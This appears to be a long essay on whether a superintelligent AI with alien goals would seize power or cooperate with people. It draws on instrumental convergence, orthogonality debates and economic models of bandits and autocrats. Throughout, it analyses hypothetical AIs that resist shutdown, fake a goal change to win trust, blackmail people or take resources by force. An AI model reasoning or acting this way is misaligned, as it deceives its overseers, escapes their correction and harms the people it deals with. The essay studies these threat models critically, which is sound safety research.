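The idea goes back to *The Basic AI Drives*, in which Omohundro (2008) called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. *AI prediction case study 5* assesses his argument and finds strong evidence in his paper that an AI could end up with these drives. It distinguishes this from the stronger claim that an AI very likely would.

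Bostrom expects nearly any AI to want knowledge, technology and resources, among other things, and science and markets produce all three. So AIs with very different goals would have an interest in what these arenas produce. But Bostrom also points out that handloom weavers may have had good reasons to oppose mechanised looms, which made textile production more efficient but threatened their livelihoods. An AI might likewise have reason to oppose some inventions. Free human scientists would produce many that served its goals, but they might also invent better ways to monitor it or shut it down.

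Wanting resources also does not determine how an AI will get them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, writes that if others have resources, an AI will be motivated to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". The same goal could lead to any of these, depending on which works best. The same is true of wanting to stay in existence. In Omohundro's example, a robot that wants only to win chess games has a reason to permanently stop a roboticist it expects to keep trying to unplug it. But if attacking him would probably get it unplugged, it has a reason to leave him alone.

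One reader of Brin's post suggested that an AI would care about dominance only if the things it needed were scarce. Bostrom gives a reason to think they nearly always would be. Even an AI that wanted only 32 paperclips could use more resources to check repeatedly that it had really made 32. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the AI would keep going if it had nothing better to do and lost nothing by using the resources. If seizing them carried even a small risk of a fight, though, an AI with such a modest goal might well stop checking and leave the rest alone.

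*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a mathematical version of the argument that an AI has reason to seize resources. It is partly a reply to Waser and Hall, who had argued that AIs would behave ethically because trade and cooperation are useful for many goals. The paper models the universe as a set of separate regions. An agent tries to bring about the combination of final states that it values most, and it can use resources from one region in another.

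Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider an agent that does not care what happens in the region where humans live. They prove that if the agent can get more resources out of that region than it puts in, and these would let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal plan includes taking resources from the region. This remains true if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

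The proof weakens the hope that a powerful AI would ignore us. Abundant resources in space would not change the result, because an AI could use both those and the Earth's. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that each square metre of land receives on the order of ten million joules of sunlight a day, so the Earth is worth exploiting unless doing so uses more resources than it yields.

But the proof does not show that the AI would use force. In the model, any action that yields new resources counts as taking them, including buying steel from a willing seller. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their agent would trade as long as trade brought in more than force, and they call it reasonable to expect trade if the AI is not much more powerful than the whole human race. Their worked example looks grimmer partly because it leaves trade out. It is a toy universe of ones and zeros in which the agent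 can burn a digit for energy or spend energy to flip one, and nothing in the human region can make anything, refuse an offer or fight back.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that AIs that might defeat humanity but could not count on it are less dangerous than the usual analysis of all-powerful AIs suggests. They would be less likely to win a conflict and therefore less inclined to start one. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that a misaligned AI would most likely cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them. But the essay bases this on how agents with some power over one another tend to settle down, which would no longer be a guide if humans lost their power over the AI.

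Seizing things may not always make an AI more powerful. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but doubts that this claim predicts much, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. For instance, an AI might have to choose between owning every factory in one country and being a trusted supplier to factories in a hundred countries. Each option gives it powers the other does not, so an AI that wanted power could reasonably choose either.

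### Catastrophic goals and catastrophic means

Even if the payoffs favour trade, that would not show that the AI's goals are safe. A goal is catastrophic if achieving it would itself be a disaster for humans, such as the goal of a planet without people. A means is catastrophic if it would be a disaster for humans whatever its purpose. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an AI has the harmless goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, but uses the catastrophic means of consuming the Earth to build supercomputers.

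The instrumental reading is only about how an AI pursues its goal. If Minsky's AI could get more computing power by paying for it than by seizing it, it would have a reason to leave the Earth intact, and we might get the proof it was built to find. If an AI's goal is catastrophic, cooperation can only delay the disaster. An AI that wanted an empty planet might trade with people for decades to get what it needed to empty it. The paperclip maximiser falls between these cases. Its goal is not about people, but it wants as many paperclips as possible and could use the matter in our farmland and bodies.

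Bostrom accepts that people might arrange things so that an AI with an alien goal would do best by promoting human welfare. But he warns that if an AI that wanted only to calculate digits of pi came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

People already rely to some extent on incentives to keep others from causing harm. Omohundro cites an estimate that sociopaths make up about 4 per cent of the population, and notes that laws and enforcement usually keep them from causing harm. He recommends that people build AIs with cooperative goals and also set up similar laws for them. The laws work on sociopaths because no sociopath is stronger than the police, the courts and everyone else combined. An AI that was stronger than all of them would not have that reason to behave.

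## Does greater intelligence lead to better values?

Learning that open societies produce more does not give an AI a new final goal. But a very capable AI would think about much more than economics, and some philosophers expect its goals to improve as a result. If they are right, people could be safe even from an AI strong enough to take over, because it would not want to.

The orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent AI could have nearly any final goal, not that bad goals are likely. In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Cooper (2022) complains that people who worry about AI often slide from this claim to stronger ones. They may claim that there is a substantial chance of an unfriendly AI, or even that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated, so a friendly AI is extremely unlikely.

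What people have to show depends on how strong a claim they make. Anyone who thinks intelligence guarantees good values has to show that a brilliant AI with bad values is impossible, so the modest claim that such an AI is possible would refute them. People who think intelligence only makes good values likely can accept that claim, but they need evidence about the AIs that will actually be built. People who warn of a serious risk need such evidence too, because the mere possibility of bad values doesn't show that the risk is serious. Only those who think disaster is nearly certain need the claim that friendly AI is extremely unlikely. Brin is making a prediction, so he needs only to show that good values are likely.

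### Would a very intelligent AI discover morality?

The most ambitious argument starts from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. It has three premises:

1. There are moral facts.
2. A very intelligent AI would discover them.
3. An AI that discovered them would be motivated to act on them.

The argument that greater intelligence leads to better values assumes that moral facts exist, that reasoning can reveal them, and that an AI that discovers them will care about them. It fails if any of these assumptions is false. If there are no moral facts, the AI can discover only what people believe about morality. If there are moral facts but reasoning can't reveal them, a more intelligent AI is no better able to discover them than we are. And if the AI can discover them without caring about them, it may know that killing people for their atoms is wrong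 and do it anyway.

Realists often defend the second premise by comparing morality with mathematics. Nobody can see or touch a mathematical fact, yet we expect a superintelligent AI to know far more mathematics than we do, and realists think it would be odd if it couldn't learn more about morality too. But we tend to discover mathematical mistakes because they contradict other things we know or cause practical failures, such as a bridge collapsing. A false moral view can be perfectly consistent, and an AI that holds it can still be good at engineering. Careful reasoning might therefore make an AI's moral beliefs more coherent without making them true. Realists reply that reasoning can also reveal new truths, as it seems to when people come to see that a stranger's pain matters as much as their own. It is hard to say whether an AI that started from very different beliefs would see this too.

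The third premise depends on motivational internalism, which in its strong form is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is motivated to do it. Suppose a man says he ought to visit his father in hospital but has no motivation to go. An internalist would say his judgment isn't sincere, while an externalist would say it could be.

The argument requires both moral realism and internalism, and philosophers are divided on them. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism. Only 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, while 45 per cent favoured externalism. If opinions on the two questions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both views (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely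 than others to be externalists, so the real share is probably lower. A survey can't show whether the views are true, but anyone who relies on this argument for safety has to accept a combination of views that only a minority of specialists hold.

Many internalists also hold only a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other desires can outweigh this motivation. An AI need not be psychologically normal. Whether a superintelligent AI would be rational depends on what "rational" means. Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, though he knows exactly how much it will hurt. If he is irrational, the fault is in what he cares about, and greater intelligence would not obviously correct it. An argument that greater intelligence leads to better values therefore can't simply assume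 that a very intelligent AI would be free of such faults.

Dung argues that even strong internalism would not protect us. He considers amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well but are unmoved by it. A professor of ethics, for example, might give excellent advice and feel no wish to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a professor could exist, but they do deny that she is making a sincere moral judgement when she says that people ought to keep their promises. In the same way, an AI could say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone to make paperclips. An internalist would conclude that the AI had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but this would not make the AI any less dangerous.

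This reply shows that internalism makes the third premise safe only by making the second harder to establish. If discovering a moral fact includes caring about it, we can't assume that an AI will discover moral facts just because it is good at discovering things. On the internalist accounts that Dung describes, the amoralist lacks the motivation but may be as clever and well informed as anyone. These accounts therefore don't support a realist who insists that the unmoved AI would be missing a truth that a superintelligent AI would not miss.

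Intelligence and caring could still be connected through the way minds learn. Dung discusses a suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton, who points to evidence that psychopaths have some cognitive deficits. If a mind learns to respond to moral and non-moral considerations through the same process, it might be hard to build a very capable AI that lacked moral sensitivity. This claim is about likelihood, so an occasional brilliant psychopath would not refute it.

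Dung answers that noticing moral considerations is different from caring about them. He adds that engineers can train systems to pursue almost any reward through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to do whatever earns it a numerical reward. Some programs have learned to collect points in video games by moving in endless circles instead of playing as the designers intended. He admits that nobody knows whether such varied rewards could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligent AI. Even if only some goals would work, Railton's defenders would still need to show that those goals include concern for people.

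Even if the whole argument succeeds and a very intelligent AI does what is right, it might not do what we want. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, remark that there are some arguments for the view that human extinction would be ethically best, although they do not advocate it. Less drastically, a moral AI might decide that people manage their affairs so badly that it ought to take control, and so dominate us with good motives. To conclude that a moral AI would lead to the open society Brin hopes for, we would also have to assume that people's freedom to refuse has great moral weight.

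### Two meanings of intelligence

The main aim of Müller and Cannon is to show that the usual argument for AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct that argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

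Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but think each is true only in a different sense of "intelligence". The first is about general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given goal. They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and a general, who has to keep deciding which battles matter.

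An AI would be a threat only if it could think beyond its assigned task, and one that could do so well enough to take over the world could presumably also ask whether its goal was worth pursuing. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who fear such a program suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or decide to rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but they seem to suppose that it could not think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

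Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider all of these thoughts without concluding that they are true. A more intelligent agent can consider the claim that the moon consists of green cheese, but is less likely to believe it. If a program's only goal is to win at Go, then "better" can only mean "wins more games" when it is deciding what to do. Keeping a promise that makes no difference to its games is not better in that sense, and an intelligent program would not mistakenly conclude that it is. Häggström acknowledges that a moral realist would object to this reading of "better", which leads back to the argument about moral facts.

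Häggström also argues that an AI examining its final goal would usually keep it, because it would judge any new goal by the old one. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser could not see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that an AI that switched for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier.

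This answer protects the orthogonality thesis, but it also makes the thesis less useful for predicting what an AI will do. An AI that has made paperclips for ten years might have either goal, and we could not tell which until it had reflected. It might also have no single final goal. Häggström suspects that humans revise their goals so readily because they are confused about what they want, and he leaves open whether humans have final goals at all. An AI that learned from human writing could be just as confused. Müller and Cannon's argument is most persuasive for such an AI, because thinking might really change what it wanted. But we can't assume that the change would be for the better, just as a man torn between his career and his children may think hard and choose the career.

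The argument for catastrophe also holds if "intelligence" means only capability throughout. As Müller and Cannon would say, achieving goals across many kinds of task already involves stepping back from any one of them. But a Go program that steps back and detects its off switch is still trying to win at Go, and it doesn't need to assess whether Go matters. Dung adds that an AI might overpower humanity by surpassing us in a few strategically important fields, which need not include ethics. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

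### Changing goals to win trust

An AI might also adopt better values for selfish reasons. Other agents treat an AI according to what they think it wants, so they might treat it better if it had a different goal. If the improvement were large enough, the AI would achieve more of its current goal by wholly or partly giving it up. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a story.

People build an AI of less than human intelligence that cares only about paperclips. It makes itself more intelligent so that it can make more of them. When it reaches human level, it realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it stopped fearing them, and they would know this. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires. This is a good move by its old standard,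 because it would make no paperclips if it were switched off.

The AI then notices that everyone else still has reason to fear it. It changes its goal again, giving equal weight to paperclips, its programmers and the flourishing of humanity, and rewrites its code so that people can check the change more easily. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

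An AI with an alien goal could have a purely instrumental reason to adopt a benign one that includes caring about people. Because its goal would have changed, it would go on caring about people after they lost the power to hurt it. An AI that merely found trade profitable would turn on its partners when force became more profitable.

But Miller and colleagues say the AI has that reason only if it cares how others will treat it, others can at least partly see its goal, and changing that goal looks worthwhile by the standards of its current one. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent in existence would not need to reassure anyone. They therefore distinguish two forms of the orthogonality thesis. The strong form is that nearly any goal can be combined with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment, while the weak form is that nearly every such combination is possible in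 at least one environment. Their argument counts only against the strong form. They say the full thesis applies to an AI with no rivals, which is the case that worries people most.

The AI would also prefer to fake the change if it could. Suppose it expected to make 15 trillion paperclips if it really changed its goal and people trusted it. If it pretended, it might fool them until it could seize the world's factories and make 40 trillion, but it would make none if they caught it. Pretending would produce more paperclips on average if its chance of fooling them was above 37.5 per cent (15 ÷ 40). An AI could also change its goal sincerely after hiding a program that would later change it back. In the story, the reformed AI worries that its earlier self did this. It uses a great deal of computing power to search for the hidden program, and briefly considers destroying itself in case the program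 is there.

The goals that win an AI better treatment don't have to be kind. In one example from Miller and colleagues, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that visibly hated receiving less than $80 would probably get $80, because the other would rather have $20 than nothing. An AI could likewise give itself a desire for revenge to deter attackers, or make itself a more convincing blackmailer. It becomes kind only if the agents it has to deal with will reward kindness.

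Häggström, one of Miller's co-authors, describes a case in which a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The captor will maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser agrees, but will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor comes across if it refuses. The maximiser agrees, which is good for ecosystems only because the captor happened to value them, and a captor that valued car parks would have made it care about car parks instead.

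A goal that an AI adopts under pressure can change again under new pressure. Miller and colleagues imagine that a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each rewrites its goal to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. Both allies agree, because together the three could make so many thumbtacks. The original paperclip maximiser now wants a world without paperclips, although each change looked good by the goal it had at the time. An AI that gave humanity a third of the weight in its goal could stop valuing humanity in the same way, if it met something powerful that hated humans. It could protect itself by refusing any change that looked worse by any of its earlier goals, but then it would be less free to reassure new partners.

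So this process would give an AI benign values only if, while its goals were still changing, people were powerful enough for the AI to need their trust and could tell a real change in its goals from a fake one.

### Does the wish to dominate come only from evolution?

The arguments so far mostly suppose that an AI might start with dangerous goals and then improve. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) doubts that it would start with a desire for power. He argues that this desire comes from natural selection. Organisms competed for food and mates, and those that grabbed resources and kept rivals away left more descendants. This produced pecking orders among animals, and wars and coups among humans. AI systems have no such ancestry. People keep the ones that are useful to them, which if anything favours servility. Heylighen cites Boudry and Friederich (2025) to support the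 claim that nothing in the pressures or learning methods that shape AI would give it a desire for power.

AI did not evolve, which is a good reason to doubt that it would want power for its own sake. Some people enjoy being in charge even when they gain nothing else from it, probably because of evolution. But natural selection also gave humans sympathy, guilt and loyalty to friends, and an AI without the evolved instinct to dominate may lack these too. Anissimov made this criticism of Brin in 2009.

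The main objection is instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI could seek power without any instinct for it because power would help it achieve its goal. In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) accept that AI has no biological drives but still expect sufficiently intelligent AIs with goals to seek resources and preserve themselves.

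Heylighen thinks this objection assumes an AI that searches every possible plan for the one that best serves a single goal, and that no such AI could work. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves a turn and 60 turns, there are roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world is far more complicated. An AI that set out to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, earthquakes, rust and nesting birds, and would never finish. Any workable intelligence needs a sense of what is relevant, and Heylighen argues that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, get theirs from human writing and absorb human values along with human knowledge. He says a model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material.

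He is right that no agent can examine every plan, but an AI can overlook the termites and still notice the person who is about to switch it off. A sense of relevance also doesn't have to come from human values. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself, could not examine every possible game, so it learned which moves deserved attention by finding out which ones led to wins. This is much harder in the wider world, which lacks Go's fixed rules and clear winner, but AlphaGo Zero shows that an agent can narrow its search by pursuing one goal and learning from the results.

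Human writing is also a mixed source of values. Heylighen says that the texts a model learns from are unlikely to contain plans for murder or for overthrowing an elected government, and that public documents usually condemn such things. But these texts include history books and crime novels, and he describes history as full of conspiracies and fights for power. Mossakowski and Grass think that models also absorb the darker human drives from their training texts. An AI with an ordinary human sense of what is relevant might well think of buying up the world's steel, bribing an official or hiding a mistake from its boss, but not of making paperclips from people, because it would draw on what people do.

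Heylighen also expects an AI with many values to be safer than one with a single goal, because each value would restrain the others. That seems likely to help, but it may not be enough, since the Roman emperors he mentions also had many values.

One of Heylighen's own examples shows how an AI could do harm without any wish to dominate. An AI trying to help a user who is about to lose his job looks for damaging information about the user's boss and considers blackmail. Heylighen treats this as a real problem, and thinks training can prevent obvious cases. But the AI in this example has no selfish drive. It seeks power over the boss because that would help the user. A more capable AI with more ambitious instructions could have a similar reason to seek power over many people.

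His argument therefore gives some reason to expect that AIs which learn mainly by imitating people will have roughly human values, both good and bad. That reason weakens as developers rely more on rewarding AIs for results, because an AI can then learn methods that no human writer would have approved of or even thought of.

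## When does a powerful AI gain by leaving humans productive?

Intelligence and training may not give an AI good values. But even an AI that gave no weight to human welfare might get more of what it wants by dealing with people than by robbing them, so Premise 4 could still hold. Economists have long studied a similar question about kings, warlords and bandits, who cared little for their victims but often left them enough to keep working.

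### Cooperation between selfish players

Game theorists often study selfish agents with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will choose. In the version used in Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player therefore scores more by defecting, whether the other cooperates (5 points instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). So two selfish players who meet once will both defect and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

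The result can change if they keep meeting. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. A player who never defects gets 3 points in every round, while one who defects at the start gets 5 points once and then 1 point in every later round. Which is better depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff in the next round is worth today. One point in every round is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when

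3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. A patient player with a discount factor of 0.9 would get 30 points by cooperating and 14 by defecting. A player with a discount factor of 0.2 would do better to defect.

A player may discount later rounds out of impatience, or because the relationship might end. Cooperation also depends on the players not knowing which round will be the last. If they know, nobody has anything to lose by defecting in that round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An AI that knew when it would become too strong to punish would have such a last round.

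According to a family of results called the folk theorem, players who are patient enough can sustain almost any average payoffs possible in a repeated game, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. Some of these outcomes are very lopsided, so the cooperation that patience makes possible may not be fair.

Players can cooperate without liking each other or sharing values. Axelrod describes how soldiers in opposing trenches in the First World War often avoided shooting to kill, as long as the other side did the same. The same small units faced each other for long periods, so each side could retaliate later if the other shot to kill.

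Mossakowski and Grass apply repeated games to humans and AI, but they assume that mutual cooperation brings more gain than dominance. This assumption means the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. An AI that expected people to cooperate would lose by defecting even once, so nobody would need to threaten it to make it cooperate. But premise 4 has to show that cooperation brings the AI more than dominance, and Mossakowski and Grass assume this.

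Axelrod's analysis assumes that neither player can eliminate the other or run away. The soldiers could not end the war by themselves, so they always had to consider how the other side would respond. A powerful AI might be able to disarm people permanently, and then it would not have to fear retaliation. Refusing to trade with it might not help either. Leeson (2007) points out in *Trading with Bandits* that weak people can boycott a strong thief forever without stopping him from taking what he wants.

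### An AI that people can punish

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) asks what might restrain an AI despite this. He uses four models, each of which puts people in a weaker position than the one before. In each, the AI cares nothing for humans and wants something they own, such as zinc to make paperclips.

In the first model, the AI can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can either let it keep the zinc or take the zinc back and punish the AI, perhaps by fining it or limiting its electricity and computing power. The AI likes unpunished theft best, then trade, then punished theft, so it trades if it expects people to punish theft.

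The AI will expect people to punish it for stealing only if they would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating the theft. Suppose they would lose 50 from the theft and 20 from punishing the AI. They would punish it, and the AI, knowing this, would buy the zinc. If they would lose 80 from punishing it, perhaps because they relied on it to run their hospitals, they would tolerate the theft and the AI would steal.

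Thompson accepts that people might tolerate some theft by AIs, just as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. An AI could exploit this by stealing a little at a time, so that no single theft was worth punishing. But people who noticed would have reason to punish an early theft, even at a loss, to deter later ones.

A punishment also has to be large compared with what the AI can gain, which gets harder as AIs become more capable. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that people can rely on their power to punish an AI only if the punishment is large relative to what the AI can produce. A fine that wipes out the profit from stealing a lorryload of zinc would be trivial to an AI that could seize every mine on a continent.

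### Rival AIs

In Thompson's second model, the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but it has equally strong rivals. Each AI can rob people in its own territory but cannot stop its rivals from doing the same in theirs. People can move some of their zinc production from one territory to another.

This gives the AI a reason to take less, because if it takes everything, people leave for good and it has less to take in future. It can instead skim, Thompson's term for taking some of the zinc but leaving people enough that they stay. A patient AI will skim. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which AIs compete for people by robbing them less.

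People gain by fleeing only if the rival would treat them better. Thompson suggests that a rival might need less zinc, be more benevolent or be better suited to stealing. If every AI wanted zinc equally badly, or if they all agreed on how much to take, people would have no reason to move. People must also be able to take their livelihood with them. Miners can leave with their machines, but ore deposits and farmland stay behind.

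### The stationary bandit

In the third model, people have nowhere to go, perhaps because there is only one AI or because one is much stronger than the rest. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson to argue that people might still escape ruin.

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) describes a puzzle from 1920s China, when warlords ruled much of the country, taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for using his army to suppress bandits. Most people in his territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits, even though the bandits robbed people and left, while Feng kept taxing them year after year.

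Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, because he won't be there to benefit from it. People who expect to lose everything produce very little. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can take more in total by taking only part of what people produce, since they then have a reason to produce more. He also has a reason to keep the peace and pay for other public goods if these raise production enough. Olson calls this stake in what a whole society produces an "encompassing interest". He compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf.

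A simple example shows how far this protects people. Suppose they would produce 100 units if untaxed, and one unit less for each percentage point of tax. At a rate of 90 per cent, they produce 10 units and the ruler gets 9. At 50 per cent, they produce 50 and the ruler gets 25, the most any rate can raise. A selfish ruler would therefore choose 50 per cent, which spares people from ruin but leaves them with 25 units instead of the 100 they would keep if untaxed.

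Olson notes that a majority in a democracy would tax less than this even if it were just as selfish, because its members also earn income in the economy, which high taxes would reduce. An AI that did business in the human economy would have a similar reason to tax less. If it received a third of everything left after tax in the example above, its best tax rate would fall from 50 per cent to 25.

### When taxing beats stealing

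Thompson applies Olson's reasoning to an AI that people can neither punish nor escape. In each period, the AI chooses whether to trade, to tax or to steal. Its payoffs are:

- **S**, what it gets in the period when it first takes everything;
- **T**, what it gets in each period if it only taxes people;
- **s**, what it gets in each later period after it has taken everything, when people have little reason to produce more.

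Thompson assumes that S is larger than T and T is larger than s. He also assumes that fair trade would bring the AI less than any of these, so it never trades. Its real choice is between T in every period, and S once followed by s for ever. Taxing is at least as good when

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ, as before, gives T ≥ S − δS + δs. This rearranges to

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

The top of the fraction is what the AI gives up today by taxing instead of stealing. The bottom is how far its income falls after the first period if it steals.

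Suppose the AI would get 100 by taking everything and 10 a period afterward, or 40 a period by taxing. It then taxes if its discount factor is at least (100 − 40)/(100 − 10) = 60/90, or about 0.67. With a discount factor of 0.8, taxing is worth 200 and taking everything is worth 140. At 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and taking everything is worth 110, so the AI takes everything. The same formula can be used to work out when an AI with rivals would skim, with T as the amount it skims and s as what it gets once people have fled.

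If a period is a year, a discount factor of 0.67 is easy to meet. Someone with that discount factor would value £100 today as much as £150 in a year, and few people are that impatient. Thompson expects an AI to be much more patient than a human because it has no natural lifespan and can be backed up. He concludes that a dominant AI would probably be a "rational autocrat" that takes some of what people produce and leaves them the rest.

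But a long life does not guarantee a high discount factor. An AI that cares as much about paperclips made in a thousand years as about those made today may still want zinc now, because it can use the zinc to build more mines and factories. If these returned 60 per cent a year, 100 tonnes of zinc today would be worth as much to it as 160 tonnes in a year. Its discount factor for zinc would be 100/160, or 0.625, which is below the threshold, so it would steal to make more paperclips in the long term. Returns that high might not last, but an AI could be most tempted to steal early on, when it had few factories and many good uses for what it seized.

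An AI may also doubt that it will survive to collect next year's taxes, perhaps because it expects a rival to defeat it. Olson observes that an autocrat who expects to fall soon has the incentives of a roving bandit, so a king's subjects have a selfish reason to wish him a long life. If an AI thought it had only a 60 per cent chance of lasting another year, its discount factor would be at most 0.6, and in the example it would take everything.

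Some researchers have suggested building AIs that care only about the near future, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson concludes that this could backfire, because a powerful AI with short-term goals would acquire resources in especially harmful ways. His warning is sound for an AI that can already rob people with impunity. Before an AI reaches that point, though, short-term goals give it less reason to work towards a takeover whose benefits would come years later. Which effect matters more depends on whether the AI would otherwise become that powerful.

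### Rulers who want more than revenue

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson's account treats the stationary bandit as close to a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. An AI that wanted only zinc would fit the account better than they did, because no ideology or personal hatred would distract it from collecting taxes.

Even an AI like that would have to stay in power, and productive people might use their laboratories, computers and money against it. In Thompson's third model, people have no choices at all, so the AI runs no risk by leaving them well equipped. Adding such a risk can change the result. For an AI with a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 in the example and stealing is worth 190. If people who kept their wealth had a 20 per cent chance of overthrowing the AI in each period, after which it would get nothing, and people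 who had lost everything had no chance, taxing would be worth only about 143. The AI would then do better by stealing and leaving people too poor to overthrow it.

Thompson also suggests that the AI might limit its own power. If it committed to a fixed tax schedule, people would invest more and it could collect more. Olson thinks an autocrat can never make such a promise fully credible, because no judge in his country can overrule him. Olson also thinks people have reason to distrust the promise because nobody knows who will rule next or what the new ruler will do. An AI that did not age could avoid the succession problem, but people would still have no one to appeal to if it broke its word.

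The third model therefore gives only limited support to premise 4. An AI that taxes people who can't resist or leave has already dominated them. It keeps them productive for its own purposes and never chooses to compete with them under common rules. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning could describe a "rational slave-owner". Such an AI would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if this let it get more from them in the long run, and would avoid cruelty that reduced their output.

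### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last model, the AI can take from people only once, perhaps because many AIs have insecure claims to the same zinc. It will not be able to tax people later, so it has no reason to leave them anything. However, it cannot take zinc that people have not yet produced.

Leeson found that villagers in nineteenth-century west central Africa used this fact to protect themselves. Caravans of traders, usually 70 or 80 people, travelled inland for ivory, rubber and beeswax to sell on the coast. The traders controlled the supply of guns and most villages had no defences, so robbing a village was often more profitable than buying from it. The villagers could rarely win a fight or pursue a caravan, but they could leave the rubber in the forest until someone had paid for it. Traders therefore paid in advance, often with cloth, tobacco or alcohol, which the villagers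 used up too quickly for the traders to take back. Once a village owed a trader rubber, he also had a reason to keep its people alive and to deter other traders from attacking them.

Thompson's version works the same way. If people build up a stock of zinc, the AI steals it, so they produce only what they need for themselves, which is too little to be worth stealing. The AI can then ignore them and get what it needs elsewhere, or pay them now for zinc they will deliver later. They deliver it because the AI would otherwise take what little they have.

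Suppose ignoring people is worth 30 to the AI, and trade would be worth 60 if the zinc arrived at once. Because the AI has to wait for delivery, trade is worth only 60 × β, where β is its discount factor over the wait. The AI will pay in advance if β is at least 30/60, or 0.5. More generally, β has to be at least I/E, where I is the value of ignoring people and E is the value of trade with immediate delivery. A less patient AI leaves people alone, and they live at subsistence level.

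Here the AI trades with people even though it doesn't care about them, could easily overpower them and will never deal with them again. But the villagers' method worked badly when traders wanted slaves, because villagers, who could withhold rubber, could not withhold themselves. Leeson notes that records rarely mention these credit agreements in the first half of the century, and that the agreements became common as the slave trade declined. If an AI wanted the land under people's homes or the atoms in their bodies, people would be in the same position as the villagers whom traders wanted as slaves.

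The villagers also benefited because the caravans kept moving, so a trader could not stay for months to make sure that people collected rubber. An AI could put a robot in every mine and force people to work, which would make their threat to produce nothing much weaker. They would then be in the same position as the autocrat's subjects or slaves.

### What the models take for granted

Thompson finds that the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, occurs only if three conditions hold at once: people cannot credibly punish the AI, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI is short-sighted. He infers that the standard story, in which a powerful, misaligned AI means doom, is incomplete.

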